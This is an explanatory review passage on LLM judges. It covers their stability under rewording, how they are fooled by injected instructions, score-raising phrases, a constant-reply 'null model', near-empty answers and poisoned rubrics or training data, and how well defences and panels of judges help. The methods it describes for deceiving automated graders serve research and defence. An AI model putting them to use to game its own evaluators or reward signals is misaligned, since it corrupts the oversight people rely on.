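*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used such a judge to study a common complaint about language models, that rewording a question changes their scores. The researchers gave seven models the questions from six benchmarks, with each question worded 12 ways. For most benchmarks, they scored the replies both by rule and with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The rule-based methods included, for example, extracting the answer with a script or, for multiple choice, taking the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. The judge was given the question, the correct answer and the reply.

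Much of the apparent sensitivity to prompt wording came from the rule-based scoring. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under rule-based scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the LLM judge, the standard deviation was half a point.

The ranking of models also became more stable. The table gives the average rank correlation between wordings, where 1 means every wording ranks the models in the same order. Both columns use the same models.

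| Benchmark | Rule-based scoring | LLM judge with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On MATH, the judge had no real advantage because the script already recognised equivalent formulas. So a well-written scripted check can be as stable as a judge, at least where a program can test whether two answers are equivalent. GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, stayed fairly unstable even with the judge. The paper's headline figure for GPQA Diamond is higher, at 0.90, but it includes three proprietary models that the rule-based column leaves out. Each comparison here except the one on MATH covers only four models, so a single swap in the ranking changes the correlation a lot.

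Hua and colleagues also asked people to compare 600 replies per benchmark with the correct answers, and they report that the majority verdicts closely matched the judge's. Their kappas, from 0.67 to 0.79, measure how consistently a model answered the same question correctly across the 12 wordings, not how often people agreed with the judge. The human verdicts were the same for all 12 replies on 73% of questions overall but on only 52% of those in GPQA Diamond, so some sensitivity to wording was real.

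Giving the judge the correct answer also seems to have left little room for self-preference. On ARC-Challenge, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini each graded both models' answers. Gemini gave itself 95.1%, slightly less than the 95.9% it got from GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini gave itself 93.7%, and Gemini gave it 93.6%. However, short factual answers are the easiest to check against a reference.

### Choosing between research proposals

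*TASTE* tests judges on a task with no answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 prompts, each describing a problem. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four on each prompt. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Because the same model wrote every proposal, a judge's preference for its own writing can't favour one proposal over another.

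Even the researchers found the task hard. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of colleagues outside their pair only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Among preferences they held with strong confidence after discussion, agreement was 68%. The final benchmark keeps only 92 pairs of proposals, in each of which a researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

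The models did badly even on these cases, which should be the clearest. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and the lowest score was about 41%. The margin of error is roughly 10 points either way, so almost all of the models were indistinguishable from chance. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which lead on general benchmarks.

Part of the problem is that the models seem to favor proposals that answer their prompt well, even though they saw the researchers' rubric, which said not to focus on this. When both proposals came from the same prompt, that prompt seemed to drive 42% of the models' justifications, compared with 5% when the proposals came from different prompts. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs from different prompts. Its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about four of the 18 same-prompt pairs right, far worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues removed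 the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

Other remedies had mixed results. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%, but no other model improved consistently. Most models did better with the rubric than without it. Adding examples of the researchers' preferences helped only some models, and the models often took shortcuts from them, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

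A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had made enough effort to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, which gives the objection some support. More time might also change the researchers' labels, which record their preferences rather than which proposals would have led to better research.

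## How easily can a language-model judge be fooled on purpose?

The previous section covered outputs whose authors weren't trying to mislead the judge. But students may well try to if an LLM marks their essays, and so may developers if an LLM ranks their chatbots. They can exploit two weaknesses.

The first arises because the LLM reads the developer's instructions and someone else's answer as a single sequence of tokens. The developer can put markers around the answer, but these are also tokens, and nothing forces the model to treat the text between them only as material to grade. If the answer contains something that looks like an instruction, the judge may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It resembles the flaw that BenchJack exploited in agent benchmarks, where agents could alter the results that the grader relied on.

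The second weakness is that judges rely partly on surface signs of quality, such as a confident tone or an orderly layout. This does little harm to their accuracy on ordinary outputs, because good work often has these signs. But the signs are much easier to produce than good work, and an attacker can add them to a bad answer.

### What the attacker controls

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies, eight of which attack a judge. The survey sorts these attacks by whether they happen during or after the judge's training, but sorting them by what the attacker controls is more useful to someone who runs a judge. The figures below come from the survey.

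| Attacker controls | Attack | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| The graded text | Optimised text that makes the judge choose it over its rivals (JudgeDeceiver) | 89–99% success on open models |
| The judge's rubric | Small changes of wording that shift the judge's preferences | Accuracy down by up to 9.5% on helpfulness and 27.9% on harmlessness |
| 1% of the judge's training data | Examples that teach the judge to reward a hidden trigger | Attacker's score tripled |
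| The judge's weights | The same, with full control of the training | Attacker's score up from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5 |

JudgeDeceiver needs access to a model's internals, which an attacker doesn't have for a proprietary judge. But the attacker can optimise the text on an open model and reuse it against the proprietary one. Text optimised on Llama 3 8B succeeded 88% of the time against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% against GPT-4, so keeping the judge's identity secret gives limited protection. Cruder attacks in another study in the survey succeeded less often, averaging 50–68% on open models and 27–44% on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They worked 15 percentage points more often when they targeted the judge's system prompt instead of the submitted text.

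Changes to a rubric are hard to notice. With the altered rubrics, the judge's agreement with human labels stayed at about 0.85 on the validation benchmarks, and independent evaluators rated the altered rubrics above the originals. But the judge became less accurate in the areas the attacker targeted, and models later trained on its verdicts picked up the bias and showed it in other areas too. Filtering submissions doesn't help, because they contain nothing unusual. A developer who adopts someone else's rubric should therefore test it on labelled outputs from the area where the judge will work. Poisoned judges are also hard to detect, since the trigger can be as ordinary as a style of writing.

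Most attackers control only what they submit, and the studies below concern them.

### Phrases that raise any score

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, describe their work as the first study of such attacks on general-purpose LLM judges. They looked for a short phrase that would raise the score of any text it was attached to. Their search used a small open model, FlanT5-xl, as the judge and only 40 summaries and 24 chatbot replies. They then tested the phrases on other passages and conversations. The table shows how adding four words changed FlanT5-xl's verdicts. They searched for separate phrases for absolute scoring and for pairwise comparison, where an unaltered text wins half the time on average.

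| Quality assessed | Score out of 5 without phrase | Score out of 5 with phrase | Chance of winning a comparison with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall | 3.73 | 4.74 | 51% |
| Summaries, consistency | 3.88 | 4.35 | 57% |
| Chatbot replies, overall | 2.93 | 4.63 | 54% |
| Chatbot replies, continuity | 3.02 | 4.32 | 54% |

Under absolute scoring, nearly every text with the phrase ranked first. The phrases for absolute scoring also worked on Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5, although the researchers had not tuned them for those models. However, the effect was weaker for overall quality than for continuity, and mixed for summaries. The paper's abstract describes maximum scores regardless of the text, but this happened in only some of these cases.

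Pairwise comparison probably resisted better because a phrase has to beat the text it is compared with, which is harder than raising a single score. Tripathi and colleagues found the opposite with distracting features, which changed far more pairwise preferences than absolute scores. So the safer scoring mode depends on the kind of manipulation. Pairwise comparison also doesn't protect against a stronger search such as JudgeDeceiver, which was built to win comparisons.

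Raina and colleagues also tried a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and the attack phrases tend to read oddly. In a sample where half the texts carried a phrase, the filter's best F1 was between 0.70 and 0.82, depending on the phrase. Those scores are modest, since flagging every text would have scored 0.67. In the weakest case, the filter caught 99% of the attacks, but only 54% of the texts it flagged were attacks.

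They did not test the filter against an attacker who knew about it. JudgeDeceiver provides that test, because it optimises its text to read naturally as well as to make the judge choose the attacker's answer. Al Masoud and colleagues report that three detection methods, two of them based on perplexity, missed between 40% and 100% of its attacks.

### One reply to every question

Xiaosen Zheng, Tianyu Pang and colleagues showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) that a chatbot can top a leaderboard without answering anything. They built a "null model" that returned the same irrelevant text to every prompt and entered it in three benchmarks where an LLM judge scores chatbots. It had a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The text imitated the structure of the judge's prompt, so the judge misread what it was supposed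 to compare. The researchers didn't need the benchmarks' questions to write the text.

The 86.5% is the figure after AlpacaEval corrected its scoring to stop long answers from winning. The correction did nothing against this attack because the attack didn't depend on length. A benchmark's operators could easily check whether a system gives the same reply to different questions, but an attacker who knew of the check could vary the irrelevant part of the reply.

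### Near-empty answers

The judges in these studies had no correct answer to compare with. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges often pass empty answers even when they have a reference answer, which makes them more accurate on ordinary outputs. They noticed the problem when a model in training collapsed into writing little more than the opening words of a solution, and its judge kept rewarding it.

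They then tested ten near-empty replies on about 18,000 questions from five collections, three of them in mathematics. The replies were a blank space, punctuation marks and stock phrases that introduce a solution. Each judge received the question, the correct answer and the reply, and had to classify the reply as matching the answer or not. The table compares the false acceptance rates with the judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a set of ordinary answers that people had labelled. The worst case is the highest false acceptance rate for any one reply on any one collection.

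| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Near-empty replies accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

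Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are almost equally accurate at judging ordinary answers, but Qwen accepted over four times as many near-empty ones, such as a lone punctuation mark. An accuracy test on ordinary answers doesn't reveal this fault because hardly any of them are near-empty.

Larger models were not consistently harder to fool. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest had the fewest false acceptances but was almost useless as a judge. False acceptances rose in slightly larger models, fell at 7 to 14 billion parameters and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution rather than with the reply they are judging.

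The results of removing the question from the prompt support this explanation. Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rate fell from 88% to zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 79% to 3% on MATH, a harder set. Removing the question is a simple fix when the reference answer is a number or formula. The rate fell only from 62% to 50% on NaturalReasoning, a collection of open-ended questions where the judge often needs the question to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

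Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts was unreliable. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average rate from 67% to 51% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 40%.

#### Retraining the judge

The last two judges in the table are versions of Qwen2.5-7B that researchers trained to compare answers with references. Multi-sub RM, from an earlier project, was trained on 160,000 graded answers. For Master-RM-7B, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples, each containing only the first sentence of a solution and labeled "no". The added examples included none of the ten test replies.

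Most of the improvement came from the original training, which cut the average false acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The added examples lowered the average to 0.1% and the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%. Compared with Multi-sub RM, accuracy fell by half a point on VerifyBench and rose on its harder version. For a team that already trains its own judge, adding 20,000 truncated solutions takes little extra work.

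The study didn't test the retrained judge against an adaptive attacker. The researchers searched 1.5 million sentences for ones similar in meaning to the original replies, which showed how easily an attacker could find new ones. GPT-4o accepted the six they tried 5% to 26% of the time on average, depending on the collection, and accepted one of them up to 50% of the time. But the researchers report these tests only for GPT-4o. The extra training examples also cover just one kind of bad answer, so the results are weak evidence of whether the judge would reject a long, plausible solution that is wrong.

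### Fifteen attacks compared

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, built RobustJudge, a framework for testing many attacks in the same way. The current version covers 15 attacks, eight defences and 13 models. Eight of the attacks use fixed texts or simple changes, and the other seven search for text that fools the judge. To test an attack, the researchers alter a deliberately poor answer and check whether the judge then gives it a higher score or prefers it to a good reference answer.

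The most effective attack combined several fixed texts. On machine translation, it succeeded 94.6% of the time under absolute scoring and 51.1% under pairwise comparison. It beat the more elaborate searches, though those searches had limited computing budgets.

Both figures can include attacks that gained nothing. Under absolute scoring, an attack succeeds if the judge's score rises more, or falls less, than an automatic measure of the answer's quality. In one test from the early version, deleting the whole answer lowered its score by about one point out of ten, but this counted as a success 93% of the time because measured quality had fallen further. The judge did fail there, but in a way that is not much use to an attacker. In pairwise comparison, any failure to choose the reference counts as a success, including mistakes the judge would have made without the attack, so attacks on a judge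 that chose at random would succeed 50% of the time.

Attacks also worked better on some tasks than others. Averaged over three attacks and four judges, the pairwise success rate was 74% for summaries of code, 70% for summaries of text, 35% for translation, and 28% to 31% for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Summaries have no single right answer, so superficial changes are harder to tell from real improvements. Judges also differed widely on the same task. In mathematics, the average success rate ranged from 7% against Qwen2.5-7B to 60% against Mistral-7B.

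#### Choice of prompt

A developer can change the judge's prompt more easily than its model. Li and colleagues tested three widely used prompt templates, and one they had optimised by changing one component at a time, on translation. The table gives the average success rate of three fixed-text attacks.

| Judge | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 11% | 2% | 3% | 6% |
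| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 15% | 10% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 62% | 44% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 1% | 43% | 1% |

Al Masoud and colleagues summarise this as a difference of up to 40 percentage points, which roughly matches these averages. The difference can be larger for a single attack. One of the three attacks never worked on Llama 3.1 with the Arena-Hard template but worked 73% of the time with Google's. No existing template was best for every model, so a developer can't safely copy one that worked well on another model.

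The optimised template had the lowest average across the four judges, at 7% compared with 19% to 25% for the others. The researchers tuned it on one judge, one attack and one language pair, and the benefit carried over to other models and attacks. But the attacks were fixed texts, so the result doesn't show how well the template would resist an attacker who had read it.

The optimised template tells the judge to write its own answer before comparing the candidates. Zhao's team suspects that writing an answer first causes false acceptances. The two may be compatible, because Zhao's judges already had a correct answer and RobustJudge's pairwise prompt doesn't identify one. A judge without a reference answer can check the candidates against its own, but writing one may distract a judge that already has a reference from the reply.

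#### Separating instructions from data, and filtering

The obvious remedy for prompt injection is to tell the judge which text it should grade. Li and colleagues tested four versions of this, three filters, and a method that splits words into unusual tokens to disrupt an attack. Without a defence, about 60% of attacks succeeded in most comparisons. The last column gives the share of honest answers that the filters let through and, for the other methods, how well they preserved the judge's normal scores.

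| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Ordinary grading preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Markers around the graded text | 61% | 93% |
| Reminders before and after the text | 64% | 92% |
| Warning about manipulation | 62% | 93% |
| Structured format with reserved markers | 60% | 84% |
| Perplexity filter | 28% | 43% |
| Perplexity filter on short passages | 22% | 40% |
| LLM that looks for manipulation | 27% | 67% |
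| Splitting words into unusual tokens | 17% | 30% |

Markers, reminders and warnings did not lower the attack success rate. The structured format lowered it by only about six points, from a slightly higher starting rate. This format is adapted from StruQ, a defence that normally also trains the model to follow only the trusted part of its input. RobustJudge tested the formatting without the training, so the result is not evidence against the full method.

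The other four stopped many attacks but disrupted ordinary grading. The LLM detector offered the best trade-off, but it blocked a third of honest answers and needed an extra model call for each answer. If ten of 1,000 submissions contained an attack, it would block about 330 of the 990 honest ones. It might still be useful for choosing which submissions a person should read, if the developer can afford to have someone read that many. The table probably overstates how well all eight defences would work against an informed attacker, because the fixed-text attacks don't adapt to a defence.

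### Do stronger models resist better?

The evidence that stronger models are harder to fool is mixed. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus resisted injected instructions better than open models did, and o1 accepted fewer near-empty replies than GPT-4o. But Claude 4 Sonnet, a newer and more accurate judge than GPT-4o, was fooled more often in its worst case, when it accepted a blank reply on 58% of the MATH problems.

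RobustJudge includes GPT-5 and two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, but Li and colleagues found no consistent advantage for reasoning or for stronger models. In the early version, seven attacks succeeded on average 69% of the time against JudgeLM-13B, a small model trained for judging, 71% against GPT-4o and 75% against DeepSeek-R1. The attacks distorted DeepSeek-R1's scores far more than GPT-4o's, though, by an average of 5.6 points out of ten compared with 1.2, after allowing for changes in quality.

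All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a weak guide to the leading models of late 2026. Newer models may well reject blank replies and crude injected instructions, since developers can train on examples of both. Greater ability is less certain to fix the underlying problem, which is that the judge reads its instructions together with the text it is grading. Attackers can also use stronger models to search for new attacks.

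A judge that resists known attacks can still be fooled. Li and colleagues tested PAI-Judge, a commercial judge on Alibaba's cloud platform, without access to its internals. The standard attacks had almost no effect, and a worthless answer kept its score of 2 out of 10. A large amount of irrelevant filler also had no effect alone, but when the researchers combined it with an optimised text, the score rose to 8. A version built on a larger model could also be fooled, but it took more filler. The researchers reported the flaw to Alibaba before publishing.

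## Is a panel of several models better than one judge?

A developer who doesn't trust a single judge can ask several and combine their verdicts. The mathematical case for this dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem. If all voters are equally accurate, are right more than half the time, and err independently of one another, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. When each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority verdict is right 78% of the time with three judges and 90% with nine.

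A panel's advantage over one judge depends on its members being right more than half the time and making different mistakes. If three judges are each right 40% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 35% of the time. If nine judges always make the same mistakes, their majority is no more accurate than any one of them.

### Three small judges against GPT-4

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed using a panel of small judges from different developers instead of one large judge. The panel was Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions, each judge decided whether a model's answer was right by comparing it with the correct one, and the panel's grade was the majority verdict. The table gives each grader's agreement with human annotators, measured by kappa. Exact match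 is a script that checks whether the model's answer contains the text of the correct one.

| Grader | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.651 | 0.827 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

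The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets, but voting explains little of its lead. Haiku alone did better than the panel on HotpotQA, and the best single member trailed the panel by only 0.014 and 0.004 in kappa on the other two sets. The panel led mostly because the small models were better at this task than GPT-4. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 did worse than a text search. Verga and colleagues suspected it was reasoning too much about whether the answers were true. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on that set from 0.627 to 0.725.

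The panel was also meant to dilute each judge's preference for its own family of models. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second among chatbots, while voters on Chatbot Arena ranked that version fourth. The panel's ranking correlated more closely with the voters' (0.92) than GPT-4's did (0.82) or any member's (0.88 at best). On multi-step questions, the panel's estimates of models' accuracy also deviated least from the human estimates, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points against 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the worst judge. A panel doesn't remove the preference, though, because a member that favours its own family still has a third of the vote.

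The panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo at the prices of the time because its models were smaller. Any one of them alone would have cost even less.

### Nine judges, two effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far real judges are from independence. Nine models from seven families each labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more likely explanation of an event. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label served as the ground truth.

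For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation φ between their errors, which is 1 if they always err on the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. A standard formula from survey statistics converts the average φ into effective votes, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the *k* judges on the panel:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

On MNLI the average φ was 0.391, so nine judges supplied 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 effective votes. The first five supplied 1.96. As the number of judges grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, so adding similar judges would never raise the total above about 2.6.

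All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. Their individual error rates ranged from 28% to 36%, so we would expect only 0.04 such items if their errors were independent. Differences in item difficulty make shared errors more likely, but accounting for them still predicts fewer than one. On about half of the 51 items, the judges wrongly answered "contradiction", so they may share a looser idea of contradiction than the annotators had.

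Kohli also simulated how accurate a majority vote would be if the same judges erred independently (last column). The last row adds RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two answers.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Panel with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
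| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. The average correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Weighting the more accurate judges more heavily added at most 0.2 points. Asking the judges to reason before they answered made their errors more alike. For six of the nine judges, dropping that judge alone would have raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI.

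By the same formula, ten people supplied between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. That comparison favours people, because their own most common label defines the right answer, so a mistake that most of them share counts as correct.

Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern with newer models and with judges built on a different principle. LLM judges repeated 96% of the errors about which Jev, the cheap decision model, was most confident, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were unrelated to Jev's. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. Some of these shared errors are debatable, since the human raters had often disagreed about the same items. The median verdict of a panel was not significantly more accurate than its most accurate member on any of nine test sets.

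### Thirty-two judges

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated Kohli's analysis on the same three datasets with 32 mostly newer models. By Kohli's measure, the 32 judges supplied 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes, slightly fewer than Kohli's nine judges did.

That measure treats every verdict as right or wrong, but sometimes a developer wants to know how opinion divides, such as what share of people would find a comment offensive. Suppose 60% of people choose label A, 30% choose B and 10% choose C. A judge that picks B and one that picks C are both wrong by the majority standard, but their errors differ and partly cancel when the developer averages the panel's labels.

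Li, Yu and Li therefore also asked how many randomly chosen people would match the full human distribution as closely as the panel did. If one person's label has an average squared error of *J*, the average of *m* people's labels has an error of *J*/*m*. On MNLI, *J* is about 0.454 and the panel's error was 0.197, so the panel matched 0.454 / 0.197 ≈ 2.3 people. On the other two datasets, it matched 3.8 and 3.4 people.

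A third measure, based on how varied the judges' errors are, gave between 4.2 and 6.5. It makes the panel look best but is the least useful alone, because it ignores how large the errors are and whether they cancel out. A claim that a panel is "worth" some number of people could refer to any of these measures, so it helps developers to check which one is meant.

By any of these measures, adding judges soon brings little benefit. Li, Yu and Li project that doubling the panel from 32 to 64 models would add the equivalent of about a tenth of a person or less. Changing the panel's members helped more. Starting with the five or seven most accurate models, they searched for the best panel they could get by replacing one or two. The swaps increased the variety of errors by 25–56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The models they removed all ranked among the six most accurate, and the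 replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The strong models were making many of the same mistakes, so each added little to the others.

I expect smaller gains on new data, because the researchers compared thousands of possible panels and scored them on the same items they used to choose among them. A difference of 0.1 points is one item in 1,000.

### Better than the average judge, often not the best

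These results are compatible. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI and the worst scored 64.4%, so the panel's 72.0% was a clear improvement on a typical member, but not on the best one. Kohli says the findings differ because Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge. That is only partly right, since their panel also beat its best member on two of three datasets, though by tiny margins.

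The value of a panel therefore depends on whether the developer knows which judge is best. The best judge varies by task. In Kohli's panel, it was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. Without labelled outputs, a developer has to guess which judge is best, and using a panel reduces the risk of relying on a poor one.

A developer with labelled examples can measure each judge's accuracy directly. If a judge is right 80% of the time, 200 labels give a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. That is enough to rule out poor judges but not to separate the top few, where a wrong choice does little harm. Developers need such a sample to validate a judge anyway, so instead of paying for a panel to guard against choosing a poor judge, many could spend the money on more labels.

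Another way to use two judges is a cascade, in which a cheap judge answers first and passes only its uncertain cases to a more expensive one. The second judge can correct an error only if it doesn't make the same one. In simulations by Rao and Callison-Burch, cascades that started with Jev usually matched the best LLM judge at less than half its cost. When the second judge was a small LLM, these cascades beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with the cut-off for passing on cases tuned on the test items.

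### Majority, average or unanimity

Majority voting suits pass-or-fail verdicts. On a five-point scale, three judges often produce no majority, so Verga and colleagues averaged the scores when they ranked chatbots. An average reflects how high or low each judge's score is, but one extreme score can shift it. Scores of 4, 4 and 10 out of ten have an average of 6 and a median of 4.

A unanimity rule accepts an output only if every judge accepts it. If *k* independent judges each have a false acceptance rate *a* and a false rejection rate *r*, the panel's rates are

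false acceptance = *a*ᵏ

false rejection = 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ

Suppose three independent judges each have the error rates of the Google patch judge:

| Rule | Bad patches accepted | Good patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 31% | 7% |
| Majority of three | 23% | 1% |
| Unanimity of three | 3% | 20% |

Majority voting lowers both error rates a little. Unanimity nearly eliminates false acceptances but almost triples false rejections. If the three judges always erred together, all three rows would show 31% false acceptances and 7% false rejections. Real panels fall between that case and the independent errors the table assumes, so unanimity prevents fewer false acceptances than the table suggests and adds fewer false rejections.

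Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested unanimity in judging database queries. Six open models each wrote a query for each of 82 requests about an online shop. The researchers ran every query on ten versions of the database and counted a query as correct only if its results matched those of a human-written query on all ten. They then used the same six models as judges and tried all 63 possible panels.

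Single judges varied widely. Some accepted almost every correct query but also more than 60% of the incorrect ones. The best panels of two or three judges accepted nearly all the correct queries and less than about 60% of the incorrect ones, which is still a poor filter. With four or five judges, almost every panel accepted few incorrect queries, but the panels also rejected noticeably more correct ones. At every size, results depended on which models were on the panel. Panels that included both of OpenAI's open models were often near the top, and those with models that were weaker at writing queries were often near the bottom.

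Ullah and Serwadda did not test majority voting, so the study can't show which rule is better. Five of the six models answered almost every request correctly, so there were probably few wrong queries to catch, which makes the false acceptance rates imprecise.

In Kohli's data, all nine judges chose the same label for 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 29 of those labels (9%) were wrong. If the judges had made errors independently, only about 0.02% would have been wrong. The 9% error rate is still much lower than the majority vote's 28% across all items. A developer could accept the unanimous verdicts and send the other 681 items to people, if a 9% error rate is tolerable and the budget allows that much human work.

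Sending only the disputed items to people has a blind spot, which Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe mathematically. Split each judge's error into a part *c* that all judges share and a part *u* of its own. If these parts are independent, the error of the average of *k* judges has variance

Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*k*

Adding judges shrinks the second term, *u*, but not the first, *c*. Disagreement among the judges depends only on *u*, so it contains no information about *c*. If an output were one point worse and every judge overrated it by one more point, the scores would be the same. Afrin and Shihab conclude that finding shared errors takes evidence from outside the panel, such as a human label or a scripted check. People should therefore also review a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.

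### Panels under attack

An attacker has to fool more than half the judges on a panel that decides by majority, and all of them on a panel that must be unanimous. How much harder this is than fooling one judge depends on whether an attack that works on one also works on the others. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) measured this transfer for four kinds of injected instruction, using three open models and two frontier models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

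| Attack developed on | Used against | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Open model | Another open model | 51–63% |
| Frontier model | Open model | 39–52% |
| Open model | Frontier model | 22–35% |
| Frontier model | Another frontier model | 21–32% |

Other attacks transfer much better. JudgeDeceiver's optimised text, for example, carried over from an open model to proprietary ones. In RobustJudge, Li and colleagues found that manipulations tailored to the judging process transferred more reliably than isolated changes to the text. Near-empty replies fooled both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B most of the time, so they would probably have fooled a panel of the two. Transfer rates can also understate the danger from an attacker who has access to the panel's members. Raina and colleagues' direct attacks on Llama 2 worked at least as well as phrases carried over from a smaller model.

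The main evidence on whole panels comes from the same experiments as the transfer rates. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis by Maloyan (2026), analyses those experiments further. The panel evidence concerns the strongest of the four attacks, an automated search that adjusts its text according to the judge's responses.

| Grader | Attacks that succeeded |
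|---|---|
| Most vulnerable single judge (Gemma 3 4B) | 73.8% |
| Least vulnerable single judge (Claude 3 Opus) | 42.9% |
| Panel of three | 39.4% |
| Panel of five | 26.8% |
| Panel of seven | 19.3% |

The thesis highlights the drop from 73.8% to 19.3%, but a developer could have simply chosen the better single judge, Claude 3 Opus. Compared with that judge, a panel of seven cut successful attacks by more than half, while a panel of three made no clear difference. Panels from a single model family helped less than mixed ones.

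It isn't obvious why the larger panels did so well. Both works name only five judges, yet report panels of seven without listing the members. Under the jury theorem, adding judges this easy to fool should help the attacker. If the search had fooled each of the five named judges independently, at the rate it achieved against that judge alone, it would have fooled a majority about 66% of the time, but the reported figure for a panel of five is 27%. The most likely explanation is that the search tuned each text against one judge, and the text then had to fool the others too. The panels may also have included judges that were harder to fool.

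Letting judges read each other's opinions gives attackers another way to manipulate a panel. Shu (2026), in *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels*, studied seven judges that compared answers to questions about images. Before giving a final verdict, each judge read a statement about the image that supposedly came from another panel member. On the larger of two datasets, false statements written to mislead the judges overturned 35% of initially correct verdicts. The attacker must alter the messages between judges, which someone who only submits an answer normally can't do.

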